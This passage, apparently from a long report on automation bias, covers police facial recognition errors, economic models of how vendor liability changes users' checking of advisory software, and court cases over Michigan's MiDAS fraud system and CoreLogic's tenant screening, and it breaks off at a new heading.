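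According to the inspectors, quoted by LBC, some investigators did not know that a result was "intelligence rather than evidence" and that they had to make further inquiries before acting on it. The inspectors also found a small number of cases in which officers relied too heavily on results and took inappropriate action. Experienced investigators generally understood the technology's limits. Less experienced investigators tended to understand them less well but were more likely to request searches, according to Biometric Update.

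These findings cast doubt on an earlier assurance. After tests showed that the Police National Database algorithm was biased, the Home Office's *Summary accuracy and equitability evaluation of Cognitec FaceVACS DBScan ID v55* stated that the police were confident their training and working practices protected the public. An investigator who treats a result as evidence does not provide that protection. The inspectors could not say for certain whether the bias had contributed to any wrongful arrests.

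Britain has had wrongful arrests of this kind. According to New Statesman's *Who polices policing AI?* (2026), Thames Valley Police's software matched Alvi Choudhury, a 26-year-old from Southampton, to footage of a burglary 100 miles away in Milton Keynes. He said he had never been there. Big Brother Watch says police held him for nine hours.

Training could help an investigator who mistakes a facial recognition result for evidence, by teaching her that it is only a lead. An investigator who already knows this but can't be bothered to check is more likely to change if a supervisor refuses to send a warrant application to court without further evidence.

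### Rules that treat a match as a lead

Many police forces say that a facial recognition result is only a lead. Under Western Australia's rules, an alert is not by itself a ground for arrest. Jacksonville's sheriff, T.K. Waters, told a reporter in 2025 that he would probably kick an officer out of his office for offering him a facial recognition hit as probable cause.

Such a rule would not necessarily have protected Richardson. His case file contained a match and two identifications, so it looked as if detectives had followed up a lead. If a rule requires "corroboration" without defining it, a line-up is enough to satisfy it, even if the line-up's result depended on the match.

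Detroit police wrongfully arrested Robert Williams in 2020 after an incorrect facial recognition lead, and the city settled his lawsuit in 2024. According to Eurasia Review, the settlement bars detectives from holding a line-up based on the software's lead alone, or seeking an arrest warrant based only on the lead and an identification from a resulting line-up. Detectives must document independent and reliable evidence, and a supervisor must review it.

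If the prosecutors' account of probable cause in Richardson's case is right, Detroit's rule would have barred the warrant. The sheriff's office says it also had other information, but did not describe it in its statement. If that information connected Richardson to the car in some other way, a warrant might have been possible even in Detroit.

Eurasia Review suggests that police everywhere ask what reliable evidence would remain if they took the software's suggestion out of the file. This test is useful, but read strictly it excludes too much. Suppose a face search leads police to a man, and they find the stolen car's spare key in his kitchen. They would never have looked there without the software, yet an innocent lookalike is no more likely than anyone else to have the key. A better test is whether the same evidence could easily have turned up against an innocent person who resembled the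 culprit. Fingerprints, a key and phone location records all pass this test. A line-up fails it, and so does a second officer's opinion of the same two photographs, which means the EU's two-person rule has this weakness too.

Under Detroit's approach, police who have only footage and a witness's memory may have to leave a guilty person free while they look for more evidence. The rule also works only if people follow it. A supervisor who reads only the detective's summary will see the same score and identifications that persuaded the detective. The settlement binds only Detroit, and its terms alone do not show whether wrongful arrests there have become less common.

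### What the police gain from the technology

Police value face searches mainly for their speed. The Home Office's *Police use of facial recognition factsheet* (2023) cites a South Wales Police study in which identifications took around fourteen days without the technology and typically minutes with it. The factsheet also gives the example of Craig Walters, who attacked a woman he had followed off a bus. South Wales Police used facial recognition on CCTV images to help arrest him within 48 hours, and a court jailed him for life in 2021. The inspectorate adds that searches have reduced the need to publish suspects' pictures in the media, which spares some innocent people embarrassment.

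In the US government's evaluation, the 16 leading facial recognition algorithms each miss fewer than 1 per cent of the people they should find when false positives are held at 0.3 per cent, according to The Conversation's *Facial recognition technology used by police is now very accurate*. A detective is right to take a result from such a system seriously as a lead if the image is good enough.

The number of crimes the searches solve is harder to establish. The inspectors found that UK forces generally could not show a clear improvement in performance. According to Biometric Update, the government has acknowledged that it keeps no central record of arrests or convictions resulting from live facial recognition.

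Mike Neville, a former Metropolitan Police detective, thinks people make most of the force's identifications. The New Statesman reports that he used a freedom of information request to find that the force had identified the suspects in 10,431 of 17,760 images in the year to March 2025. Software accounted for 2,126 of those identifications, or about a fifth. Neville founded a police unit of people with exceptional memories for faces, so he has a stake in the comparison. His figures don't show how many images the police ran through the software, or how many of the 2,126 suspects people would have recognised without it. The software is well worth having if people would have missed most of those suspects.

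### Why the known cases cannot give an error rate

By June 2026 the ACLU had identified at least 15 people, including Dillon and Richardson, whom US police had arrested since 2019 because of bad facial recognition results. Calculating an error rate would require a count of all arrests that began with a facial recognition search. The 15 known cases would be 1.5 per cent of 1,000 such arrests, but 0.015 per cent of 100,000.

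The number 15 is also a minimum, because cases can take years to become public and some may never do so. Police arrested Kimberlee Williams in Oklahoma in 2021 on a Maryland warrant that followed a false match, and the ACLU described her as the fourteenth publicly known case in April 2026. Richardson had timesheets from a job 400 miles away, but a man who lived near the supermarket and had spent the day alone at home would have had no such proof and might have pleaded guilty to get a shorter sentence. People with strong alibis are therefore overrepresented among the public cases.

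CaraComp cites a Washington Post analysis of eight wrongful arrests, in all of which police had skipped at least one basic investigative step. Detectives may skip the same steps in many cases where the software has found the right person, but journalists have little reason to look into those. This makes it difficult to learn from the wrongful arrests alone what careless detectives do differently. To find out how much the steps help, researchers would have to compare wrongful arrests with correct ones.

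A wrongful arrest does not prove what the officer was thinking. The Jacksonville detective may have believed the 85 per cent score and treated the line-ups as a formality. He may have distrusted the score but believed the witnesses. Or he may have had doubts but too many other cases to phone an employer in North Carolina. Any of these would have led to the same arrest. Only the first would clearly be automation bias, since in the second he looked for other evidence but misjudged its worth.

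The detective's notes, the full list of candidates or his testimony under oath might help distinguish these explanations, and Dillon's lawsuit could produce such evidence about the officers he is suing. It would also help to know what officers believed about the software. Action News Jax asked the Jacksonville Sheriff's Office how accurate its system was, and the office replied with a statement that gave no error rate. The detectives may have known the rate or assumed that someone else had checked.

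## How vendor liability changes the user's effort

If the law makes a vendor pay part of the damage from a wrong decision, the user has less of her own money at stake and so less reason to check the software. But if she also learns from the vendor's payment that the software is worse than she thought, she has more reason to check it. Obidzinski and Oytana (2025) provide an economic model for weighing these two effects in *Advisory algorithms, automation bias and liability rules*. Their main question is how society should divide the damage between vendor and user, but their model also shows what determines how hard a user works before she acts on a prediction.

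### The decision in the model

The vendor chooses the software's accuracy and price, and the user decides whether to buy it. If she does, she sees its prediction, chooses how much effort to put into judging the case, and then takes either a safe action or a risky one that could harm someone else.

In the housing benefit example, leaving the payment alone is the safe action and stopping it is the risky one. If the claimant hid wages, stopping his payment may save public money or achieve nothing, because the wages may have been too low to affect his entitlement. If he hid nothing, stopping the payment harms him.

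Through judgment effort, the caseworker can learn whether stopping a flagged payment would be worthwhile if the flag were right. If she learns that it would achieve nothing, she leaves the payment alone. Otherwise she stops it. She never stops payments that aren't flagged.

This effort consists only of working out whether wages of that size would matter. She doesn't open the file and find the passport copy to check whether the wages belong to this claimant. If the amount wouldn't matter, she leaves the payment alone, which protects a man who never earned the wages, but she doesn't discover that the flag was wrong. The division of labour makes more sense in Obidzinski and Oytana's medical example, where the software predicts whether a patient has cancer and the doctor judges whether the patient would benefit from intensive treatment.

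| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| q | The software's true accuracy, which is the probability that a prediction is right (from 0.5 to 1) |
| q̃ | The accuracy that the user believes the software has |
| α | The user's liability share, which is the fraction of the damage she must pay (from 0 to 1); the vendor pays the rest |
| e | Her judgment effort, measured as the probability that she learns whether the risky action would be worthwhile |
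| v | The probability that the risky action would be worthwhile if the prediction were right |
| c | The damage if she takes the risky action on a wrong prediction |
| c_H(e) | What her effort costs her |
| c_H′(e) | Her marginal cost, meaning the rate at which that cost rises as she adds effort |

A user has an overestimation bias if q̃ is greater than q. This is the only form of automation bias in the model.

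### Why a smaller liability share and too much confidence both reduce effort

When the software flags a claim, the caseworker thinks the flag is wrong with probability 1 − q̃. Her effort can prevent the damage from a wrong flag only if stopping the payment would have achieved nothing anyway, which has probability 1 − v. The damage would be c, and she would pay the fraction α of it. Multiplying these together gives the benefit to her of extra effort. She keeps adding effort until a little more would cost her as much as it saves:

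α(1 − q̃)(1 − v)c = c_H′(e)

Each additional bit of effort is more burdensome than the last, so she stops sooner when the left side is smaller. A higher q̃ makes it smaller because she expects fewer wrong flags to catch, and a lower α does so because she pays less for those she misses. If she has no liability, she makes no effort, regardless of what she believes about the software. She also makes none if she thinks the software is perfect, regardless of how much she would have to pay.

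Obidzinski and Oytana do not put numbers into this condition or consider a user who changes her mind after hearing about a repair or a fault. The table uses invented figures to illustrate both. The software's true accuracy is 0.90, v is 0.5, c is 100, and effort costs 5e², so the marginal cost is 10e. The condition then reduces to e = 5α(1 − q̃). In every 1,000 flagged claims, 100 flags are wrong, and the last column shows how many of these wrong flags lead her to stop a payment.

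| Her liability share | The accuracy she believes in | Her effort | Payments wrongly stopped |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 0.90, which is correct | 0.50 | 75 |
| 1 | 0.96 | 0.20 | 90 |
| 1 | 0.98, because she imagines a repair | 0.10 | 95 |
| 0.5 | 0.96 | 0.10 | 95 |
| 0.5 | 0.90, because someone has corrected her | 0.25 | about 88 |

When the user assumes the vendor has repaired the software, her estimate of its accuracy rises only from 0.96 to 0.98, but her effort halves because she now expects half as many errors. Halving her share of the liability has the same effect. For a user who already thinks the software is very good, assuming that it has been patched can therefore reduce checking as much as a large change in the law.

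If making the vendor pay also corrected the user's belief about the software's accuracy, she could end up checking more, even with less to lose. In this example, a user with full liability who believes the accuracy is 0.96 makes an effort of 0.20, while one with half the liability and a correct belief makes an effort of 0.25. The correction raises the error rate she expects from 4 to 10 per cent, so her effort rises as long as she keeps more than 40 per cent of the liability. A weaker correction might not raise her effort. If she came to believe the accuracy was 0.94 and kept half the liability, her effort would fall from 0.20 to 0.15.

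The simple cost formula, 5e², does not work in every case. For a fully liable user who thought the software was right only 70 per cent of the time, it gives an effort of 1.5, but effort is a probability and cannot exceed 1. The formula also lets a user be certain for a cost of 5, whereas Obidzinski and Oytana assume instead that the last bit of certainty has an infinite cost.

### Who should pay if users judge accuracy correctly

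Obidzinski and Oytana find that the user should bear all the liability if she knows how accurate the software is. She then pays for all the damage she fails to prevent, so she makes as much effort as is worthwhile for society.

The vendor pays no damages under this rule, but he still has a reason to improve the software. If an improvement would save the user $1,000 in expected damages, he can raise the price by $1,000. He will therefore make the improvement if it costs him less than $1,000, just as he would if he were liable for the damages.

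Overconfidence disrupts both parts of this arrangement. For any given accuracy, an overconfident user makes too little effort, whatever her share of the liability. In the example above, a user who believes the accuracy is 0.96 would have to pay two and a half times the damage before she made the right effort of 0.50. Obidzinski and Oytana consider only shares up to the full damage, so no share in their model would correct her effort.

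The vendor also invests the wrong amount, because the price depends on how much the user thinks an improvement is worth. If she believes accuracy has risen by two points when it has risen by one, he can charge her for two, so he keeps improving the software even when further improvements cost more than the damage they prevent. If she notices only half of each improvement, he can charge for only half and invests too little.

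### How making the vendor pay can increase checking

Sharing liability between the vendor and the user can then be better than leaving it all with the user. Obidzinski and Oytana find that sharing it might even increase the user's effort, by leading the vendor to supply less accurate software.

Making the vendor pay part of the damage can lead him to supply less accurate software if the user's estimate of accuracy rises faster than accuracy itself (q̃′(q) > 1). When the user bears all the liability, the vendor profits from her exaggerated view of each improvement. Once he shares the liability, his return depends more on the errors that actually occur, and the last improvements are no longer worth making. The user's estimate of accuracy then falls, which gives her more reason to check. But her smaller share of liability gives her less reason to check, so her effort rises only if the first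 effect is stronger.

A small fall in the user's estimate of accuracy may be enough to offset the reduction in her liability. Suppose a tenth of the liability shifts to the vendor from the user in the example who believes the software's accuracy is 0.96. Her effort will stay at 0.20 if her estimate falls to about 0.956, and it will rise if her estimate falls further. Such a small change is enough because she expects so few errors to begin with. Whether the vendor would reduce accuracy by that much depends on what accuracy costs him.

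More effort would not necessarily help claimants. If her estimate fell to 0.955 and true accuracy fell from 0.90 to about 0.897, she would make very slightly more effort but wrongly stop about 93 payments in 1,000 instead of 90. Society could still be better off by the model's measure, even with the three extra claimants harmed, because the vendor would have saved money by not making improvements that were not worth their cost.

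Vendor liability has an ambiguous effect when the user's estimate of the software's accuracy rises more slowly than its true accuracy (q̃′(q) < 1). The vendor has been investing too little, and paying for errors gives him a reason to invest more. But better software makes the user less careful, and he now pays for part of the damage she fails to prevent, which gives him a reason to invest less. If he improves the software, she checks less because she has less to pay and trusts it more. If he makes it worse, she may check more, but she also has more errors to catch.

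This ambiguous case seems more likely for good software, because a user's estimate of accuracy cannot exceed 100 per cent. If true accuracy is 90 per cent and the user believes it is 96, accuracy can still rise by ten points but her estimate can rise by only four. On average, her estimate can rise by at most 0.4 of a point for each point of real improvement. It could still rise faster than that at the accuracy the vendor chooses, so the other case is possible, but it seems more plausible for poor software.

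The conclusions have also changed between versions of the research. *Advisory algorithms and liability rules* (Obidzinski and Oytana, 2022) used an earlier model and found that an overconfident user always led the vendor to invest too little, and that full vendor liability removed the user's judgment effort altogether. Obidzinski and Oytana thought a negligence rule would generally give the best outcome. Under this rule, the vendor pays if the software falls below a minimum accuracy, and the user pays otherwise.

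By 2025 they were more doubtful about requiring a minimum level of vendor investment. A court may not know what the minimum should be or how much the vendor invested, and the vendor may not know how the court will interpret a vague standard. A minimum also doesn't stop a vendor from investing too much. In *Artificial intelligence, inattention and liability rules*, Obidzinski and Oytana (2024) reached a similar conclusion about shared liability when users pay limited attention, so the general case for sharing doesn't depend on overconfidence alone. But the best share depends on details lawmakers would struggle to measure, such as how quickly users notice improvements.

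### What happens if the buyer cannot see accuracy

The case for full user liability depends on the vendor being able to charge more for better software. In *Mitigating Generative AI Hallucinations*, De Chiara, Manna and Singh (2026) model a vendor whose investment in accuracy buyers cannot see. Users in the model have no bias and correctly expect the accuracy that the vendor has an incentive to provide. They can also spend effort checking the output, which sometimes shows that it has no basis. Such checking is much closer to opening the file than judgment effort is.

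De Chiara and colleagues first assume that buyers cannot see how accurate the software is. A fully liable user then checks as much as she should, but the vendor does not invest in improvements because he cannot charge for them. Making the vendor liable gives him a reason to invest but distorts the user's checking, so full user liability is not always best, even without bias. When they assume instead that buyers can see the accuracy, they find, like Obidzinski and Oytana, that the user should be liable. Most agencies are probably closer to the first situation, since they depend largely on the vendor for test results.

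One of the paper's graphs assumes that the risky action brings the user a gain of 4, but in 30 per cent of cases would cause someone else a loss of 20 and the user a reputational loss of 4. Checking reduces the user's payoff by 0.2 and detects 80 per cent of baseless outputs. Under the paper's formulas, a liable user checks favourable outputs if the software is right between about 57 and 95 per cent of the time, but a user whose vendor pays the damages never checks. The table applies the formulas to software that is right 85 per cent of the time before any new investment.

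| Who pays for the harm | Final accuracy | Does the user check? | Harmful decisions per 1,000 cases |
|---|---|---|---|
| User | 85% | Yes | 9 |
| Vendor | about 90% | No | 29 |

When the vendor pays for harm, harm is three times as common, but the combined gain to vendor and user is slightly higher (1.78 against 1.74 per case), even after the vendor has compensated everyone harmed. This is because the user saves the cost of checking and more often takes the risky action, which is usually profitable. With these figures, vendor liability gives the higher combined gain when the software is initially right more than about 83 per cent of the time.

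This calculation assumes that compensation fully makes up for the harm. A claimant who loses his home while waiting for a payment would probably disagree, and he might never learn that he could claim compensation. An agency that wants to avoid wrongly stopping payments cannot assume that the arrangement with the highest combined gain has the fewest errors.

Reputation can keep users checking even when the vendor pays the damages. De Chiara and colleagues count a user's concern for the people she might harm as part of her reputational loss. If that loss were 16 in the example instead of 4, a user who owed no damages would still check software that was right between about 53 and 81 per cent of the time. Vendor liability can also lead to too much checking, because some users will adopt and check poor software that they would have done better not to use.

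De Chiara and colleagues also consider a rule that makes the vendor liable if the user checks and the user liable if she doesn't. This encourages checking, but some users would check only to escape liability, and a court would need proof that they had checked.

### Whether the models fit a public agency

In both models, the person who buys the software also uses it and pays the damages. In a public agency, managers buy it, a caseworker uses it, and the agency often pays damages on her behalf. Her own share of the liability may then be close to zero even if the vendor accepts none.

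Obidzinski and Oytana's condition implies that such a caseworker would make no effort, but officials such as the child-welfare workers in Allegheny County do make some. They may care about the people affected or fear a reprimand, and both motives remain when a vendor agrees to reimburse the agency. Vendor liability may therefore weaken an official's checking less than the model implies. Her beliefs about the software's accuracy can still affect how much she checks, because they shape her estimate of how likely she is to harm someone.

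Managers are more likely than caseworkers to respond to a change in what the agency pays. If the vendor pays half of the agency's damages, extra checking time saves the agency less money, so managers might give each caseworker three minutes per claim instead of five. She would then check less because she has less time, even if her own liability and her opinion of the software stayed the same.

Officials may face criminal charges as well as damages, and a contract cannot shift any part of a criminal charge to the vendor. JOLT Digest, a Harvard legal publication, describes the fatal crash of an Uber car that was driving itself under human supervision. Uber settled with the victim's family, but prosecutors charged the driver with negligent homicide.

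Obidzinski and Oytana assume that the user pays the same share of the damage however she reached her decision. Courts may instead take into account how she decided. In *When Does Physician Use of AI Increase Liability?*, an experiment with 2,000 US adults, participants judged doctors less liable if the doctors had accepted the AI system's advice. In *How Following Medical Artificial Intelligence Advice Can Mitigate Malpractice Liability*, Tacconelli, Merane and colleagues (2026) describe US experiments in which lay jurors were also more likely to hold doctors liable for rejecting such advice.

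Suppose a caseworker would pay half the damage if she wrongly followed a flag but all of it if she wrongly overrode one, and the damage is the same in both cases. She would expect to pay less by following the flag unless she thought it was more than two-thirds likely to be wrong. Increasing the damages would give her more reason to look for evidence, but it would not change this threshold, so she would still follow some flags she thought were probably wrong. The doctors in these experiments were not benefits officials, and a tribunal might judge differently from a jury, but an official could reasonably expect similar treatment.

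The fixed decision rule also prevents users in Obidzinski and Oytana's model from rejecting a flag because they think it is wrong, and gives them no reason to make an effort when the software raises no flag. The model therefore leaves out omission errors and the official who reads contrary evidence but follows the software anyway. Obidzinski and Oytana acknowledge that the rule is not always the best one for the user, but say it suits human–machine interaction and makes the mathematics easier.

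*When Thinking Pays Off* (2025) offers a simpler model, in which the user can replace the software's answer with her own. She gets a reward for a correct decision and a penalty for a wrong one, but solving the case herself takes effort. She follows the software unless her extra accuracy, multiplied by the sum of the reward and penalty, is worth more than that effort. If she would be right 90 per cent of the time and the software 85 per cent, and the reward and penalty add up to 100, solving the case herself gains her 5 on average. She will therefore follow the software if avoiding the effort is worth 6 to her, even though she knows she would be more accurate. Making a vendor bear part of her penalty would strengthen her incentive to follow the software, and correcting her opinion of the software would not necessarily remove that incentive.

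Obidzinski and Oytana model the vendor as a monopolist who can charge the user everything the software is worth to her. An agency that buys by competitive tender may instead fix the price for several years, so the vendor could not charge more for improvements made during that period. Monopoly is more realistic once the agency has installed the software and switching would be expensive. Obidzinski and Oytana point out that a monopolist has no reason to correct a user who overrates his product, whereas a rival might want to tell her about its faults.

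They also assume that both sides can pay in full. Few police officers could compensate someone for five months in jail, and a small vendor might go bankrupt. In either case, the two sides would not pay the shares set by law.

The liability model's definition of automation bias doesn't cover all the evidence. In the model, people who underrate the software make too much effort, but Skitka's students underrated their aid and still followed most of its wrong instructions. The model may be right about overconfident users but fail to explain officials who defer because they are busy or because rejecting a flag takes twenty minutes.

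### Experiments on liability and reliance

*AI devices and liability* (Boun My, Jacob and Lefebvre, 2024) reports the experiment closest to testing whether liability changes effort. The researchers tested different ways of dividing liability for accidents caused by a device among a scientist who provides the AI, a producer and a consumer. They found that making the consumer liable gave her more incentive to control the risk of an accident when the device was only partly autonomous. This supports the prediction that effort rises with the user's share of liability. But the consumer was controlling a device, whereas an official has to decide whether to believe a prediction about somebody else.

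Boun My and colleagues also found that liability reduced misconduct by the scientist and the producer. They stress that the producer's liability gives consumers confidence in the technology, especially when the device is fully autonomous. In a benefits office, that confidence could raise a caseworker's q̃ while her share of the liability fell.

There is better evidence that information about a system's accuracy changes how much people rely on it. In *The Good, the Bad, and the Ugly* (2024), an experiment on detecting lies, participants made a guess and could then switch to the guess of an AI adviser that disagreed with them. Those who had no information about accuracy relied equally on advisers of low, medium and high quality. Those who learned how accurate their adviser was relied less on the low- and medium-quality ones, but no more or less on the best one. This fits the idea that people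 assume software is good until someone tells them otherwise. However, the experiment measured whether people switched answers, not how much effort they put into checking them, and participants got the information directly from the experimenters, not from a lawsuit or a contract.

No published experiment appears to have moved liability from officials to the developer of advisory software and measured the effect on how much officials check the software's output. Existing experiments vary either liability or information about accuracy, but the argument for vendor accountability depends on how the two interact.

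Researchers could test this by giving caseworkers closed claims with known answers and deducting money from a bonus for each payment they wrongly stopped. Half the caseworkers would lose the full amount, and the rest would lose 50 percent of it, with a mock vendor paying the remainder. Within each group, some would learn the software's true error rate and others would see only the vendor's lower figure. The most informative comparison would be between caseworkers with full liability and the vendor's figure and those with reduced liability and the true rate. If the second group opened more files, better information would have outweighed the weaker financial incentive. The experiment should also include caseworkers who are told only that the vendor is paying, because that might make them trust the software more.

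## Whether holding a vendor to account makes other users more careful

Suppose a court finds the company behind the payroll match responsible for wrongly stopped housing payments in one city. The ruling might lead caseworkers in other cities that use the same software to open more files, but only if it is public and their agencies hear about it. The agencies must also realise that their own copy may have the same fault. Their caseworkers must then lower their estimate of the software's accuracy and respond by checking its flags rather than ignoring them all.

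News of a ruling against a vendor could also make other users less careful. A caseworker who hears that the vendor lost in court may assume it has since fixed the software for every customer, or that it will pay for any remaining errors. Either belief gives her less reason to check the case file.

### How the same ruling can warn or reassure

The caseworker's response depends partly on how likely she thinks it is that her copy has the fault now. This is the chance that her copy ever had the fault multiplied by the chance that nobody has repaired it since. News of a ruling should raise her estimate of the first but may lower her estimate of the second. In the table's invented figures, 4 flags in every 100 are wrong without the fault and 14 are wrong with it.

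| What she hears | Chance her copy had the fault | Chance it is still unrepaired if so | Chance it has the fault now | Wrong flags she expects in 100 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 10% | 80% | 8% | 4.8 |
| The vendor lost, and she thinks repairs are slow | 60% | 50% | 30% | 7.0 |
| The vendor lost, and she assumes it has fixed the fault | 60% | 10% | 6% | 4.6 |
| Her version has the fault and nobody has repaired it | 100% | 100% | 100% | 14.0 |
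| Her version had the fault, but a retest shows it has gone | 100% | 0% | 0% | 4.0 |

A caseworker who assumes the vendor has fixed the fault expects slightly fewer errors than one who never heard of the case, even though she has learned that the software was probably defective. With these figures, the ruling makes her more careful only if she thinks there is more than about a 13 per cent chance that the fault remains. After a successful retest she would be right to check less, so less checking is not always a bad sign.

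How much a user checks also depends on who she believes will pay. In the liability calculation, a user left with half the liability checked more than before only if the news also corrected most of her overconfidence.

A useful notice would identify the faulty rule, the versions and settings it affects, and how often it produces errors. It would also report whether anyone has retested the repair, and on whose records. Someone at the agency would have to pass the notice on to the caseworkers, since they won't change how they handle flags if only the lawyers see it.

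A confidential settlement may give other users no information about what went wrong. The vendor pays without a court deciding whether the software was at fault, and other agencies cannot tell whether it paid because of a serious defect or to avoid the cost of a trial. If the terms prevent the claimants from sharing what they learned, other users may hear only that the case has ended, and could easily assume that the problem has been fixed.

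### Michigan's automated fraud findings

Michigan's Unemployment Insurance Agency used a system called MiDAS to find discrepancies between claimants' reports and employers' records. Judge David Lawson described how it worked in the Eastern District of Michigan's *Cahoo et al v. SAS Analytics Inc. et al* (2020). When MiDAS found a discrepancy, it sent the claimant a multiple-choice questionnaire. If she did not reply within 10 days online or 14 days on paper, it treated her as having deliberately misled the agency. Some answers also led to a finding of fraud, even if she indicated that she had not meant to give false information, and the system could not determine her intent.

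MiDAS then billed the claimant for the overpayment, plus a penalty of two to four times that amount. If she didn't pay, the state could take her tax refund and part of her wages.

Some discrepancies came from a method called income spreading, which divided a worker's earnings for a quarter evenly across its weeks. Someone who worked in January and truthfully claimed benefits in February and March could therefore appear to have earned wages in all three months.

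Patti Jo Cahoo collected benefits in the first half of 2013. In May 2014 an examiner opened a fraud case against her, and MiDAS posted a questionnaire to her online account. She said she never saw it, but admitted deleting some of the agency's emails because she was no longer claiming benefits. A year later, because she had not replied, the agency found that she had committed fraud. It billed her $34,475, including a $28,380 penalty.

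Much of this was not automation bias. MiDAS decided many cases by itself, usually at night. Staff decided others using the same "logic trees", the agency's fixed rules for finding fraud. An examiner who had to treat a claimant's silence as fraud could not change the result by reading the file. The agency's managers had more choice, since they could have changed the rules.

The agency switched off automatic fraud decisions in August 2015. Its director did so because staff had warned her that the system was finding fraud too often, according to the Eastern District of Michigan's March 2021 ruling in *Cahoo v. FAST Enterprises LLC*. Claimants did not sue the vendors until March 2017, so that lawsuit cannot have prompted the change.

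### Who was responsible for MiDAS

FAST Enterprises built MiDAS from GenTAX, its off-the-shelf software, and trained the agency's staff to use it. CSG Government Solutions, a consulting firm, advised the agency and managed the project. The agency supplied the logic trees and had the final say.

CSG's advice was inconsistent. It wanted an examiner to review MiDAS's recommended decisions, but an examiner who disagreed would have needed a manager's approval. It also urged the agency to change a culture in which staff were reluctant to find fraud because the consequences seemed too harsh for claimants. It helped write the tender document, which required a system that could decide cases "without staff intervention".

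In *AI Systems as State Actors*, Crawford and Schultz (2019) noted that legal scholars had paid very little attention to how courts should hold vendors accountable when governments use their tools unlawfully. In Cahoo's case, which raised that problem, FAST and CSG argued that they had not caused the harm because the agency made the decisions. In March 2021 Lawson refused to dismiss the claims against them before trial, ruling that a vendor could be responsible for an agency's decisions if it could have foreseen them.

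In reasoning about CSG, he relied on an earlier case in which a judge had followed a probation department's recommendation. The appeals court in that case thought it natural for a judge to adopt a neutral adviser's recommendation without investigating it. A user's deference could therefore help establish the adviser's liability, because the adviser should have expected it.

FAST also argued that it had followed the agency's instructions in good faith, but Lawson rejected this defence. He confirmed in *Cahoo v. Fast Enters. LLC* (Eastern District of Michigan, 2022) that claimants could sue both companies as state actors, meaning private parties so closely involved with a government that the Constitution's limits apply to them. He had already refused to let the case proceed as a class action.

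No jury decided whether the vendors were responsible. In *Patti Cahoo v. SAS Institute, Inc* (2023), the Sixth Circuit ruled in favour of the agency's remaining supervisors because the claimants had not shown a violation of clearly established law. In January 2024, *Contractors Settle Unemployment Fraud Algorithm Lawsuit* (Muyskens, 2024) reported that a group of Michigan claimants had dropped a lawsuit against contractors who developed an error-prone fraud-detection system. The description fits Cahoo's case.

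The vendors faced possible damages for longer than the officials did, but no court held them liable. An official elsewhere could read this as a warning about the software or as a sign that vendors end up paying.

### Whether other agencies learned from MiDAS

Lawson's rulings had already described the faults in detail, so the settlement did not hide them. But an official in another state would have struggled to work out whether they affected her own software. GenTAX was an off-the-shelf product that other agencies could buy, while the logic trees belonged to Michigan. She could correctly conclude that her copy did not contain Michigan's rules but still overlook a similar rule her own managers had written. FAST could not remove such a rule from every customer's system with a single patch.

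Even within Michigan's agency, some managers said they knew little about the problems. The head of benefit collections said she had never heard of the error rate of more than 93 per cent that the claimants alleged. The manager of the bankruptcy unit did not know about the automatic fraud decisions. The director said she was unaware of any "issues" despite the bad press, although she eventually turned off part of the system. All three were defendants and had reason to play down what they knew. But if they were telling the truth, news of a fault may not reach caseworkers in another state.

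Regulators could reach other states more directly. In September 2015 the US Department of Labor told Michigan that an automated system could not make a fraud determination. In October it sent guidance on fraud determinations to every state, and in November it formally found that Michigan's agency had broken federal rules. Guidance can change an agency's procedures even if its caseworkers don't change their opinion of the software. Michigan later banned fraud findings based solely on discrepancies that a computer had identified.

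Income spreading soon caused trouble in Australia too. Gilman (2026), in the *Harvard Journal of Law & Technology*, discusses MiDAS alongside Robodebt, an Australian scheme for recovering welfare debts. Robodebt averaged people's annual income across fortnights, which could make someone with irregular work appear to have been overpaid. Australia expanded the scheme in 2016, the year after Michigan switched off its automatic fraud decisions. Michigan's experience evidently did not prevent the expansion. But Robodebt was a different system in a different country, and no court had yet allowed a claim against MiDAS's vendors to proceed, so it provides little evidence of how FAST's other customers responded.

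There appears to be no published research on whether those customers began checking more. Michigan's own reforms are not evidence that holding a vendor to account makes users more careful, because they followed staff warnings, federal pressure and an earlier lawsuit against agency personnel.

### A landlord that trusted its screening reports

*Connecticut Fair Housing Center v. CoreLogic* involved a private landlord, but the leasing staff were in a similar position to a caseworker who receives an unexplained flag. In April 2016 Carmen Arroyo asked to move to a larger apartment so that her son Mikhail, who had suffered a brain injury, could live with her. The property manager, WinnResidential, checked his background with CrimSAFE, CoreLogic's screening software.

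The Second Circuit's *CFHC v. CoreLogic Rental Prop. Sols* (2026) describes how WinnResidential and CoreLogic divided the work of screening. WinnResidential chose which types of criminal record to look for and how far back to search. CrimSAFE applied these settings to CoreLogic's database and returned the message "Record(s) Found". The record was a pending shoplifting charge in Pennsylvania, which was withdrawn after Arroyo contacted the court there.

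The leasing agent saw the message but not the charge. CrimSAFE showed new users the full details by default, but WinnResidential had hidden them from on-site staff because it feared commissions might influence their decisions. The report included an instruction to verify that the records applied to the applicant. The agent did not verify this and told Arroyo the application had been denied. The leasing staff did not tell her why, according to the trial court's decision in *Connecticut Fair Housing Ctr et al v. CoreLogic Rental Property Solutions, LLC* (2023).

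WinnResidential later said that it did not know the facts behind CrimSAFE's criminal findings because it had "trust" in CoreLogic's reports. This is unusually direct evidence of a user citing trust in a vendor as a reason for not knowing more. But WinnResidential said this while defending itself against a discrimination complaint, and it had an incentive to shift attention to CoreLogic.

The court treated the information as accurate, so CoreLogic had no software fault to repair. The landlord had failed to consider whether one unproven shoplifting charge was a good reason to stop a disabled man from living with his mother.

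In February 2026 the appeals court ruled that CoreLogic had not caused the denial. The judges accepted that a screening company could be liable under the Fair Housing Act, but only if the harm followed directly from its conduct. WinnResidential had chosen the settings, decided what its staff could see and rejected the application. The judges also reversed a small award against CoreLogic over Arroyo's attempts to get a copy of her son's file.

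Foreseeability was enough for the claims against MiDAS's vendors to proceed, but it did not make CoreLogic liable. The two cases concerned different laws, so the rulings do not necessarily conflict. Even so, an official cannot infer from a ruling against one vendor that her own vendor will be held liable for an error.

The instruction to verify the records also helped CoreLogic, because the judges cited it as a sign that the landlord was in control. In Skitka's flight simulation, the word "Verify" beside each recommendation made no difference to errors. A vendor may therefore be able to strengthen its legal defence with a message that hardly affects what users do.

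The ruling could make other landlords more careful by reminding them that they are responsible for their decisions. But a landlord who hears only that CoreLogic won might conclude that its reports are safe to follow. No published evidence seems to show which response is more common, or whether CoreLogic's other customers changed their practices.

WinnResidential did change its decision about Mikhail. Ten days after a June 2017 hearing on a complaint against WinnResidential itself, it let him move in. Nobody sued CoreLogic until ten months later.

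### What happened when researchers named vendors

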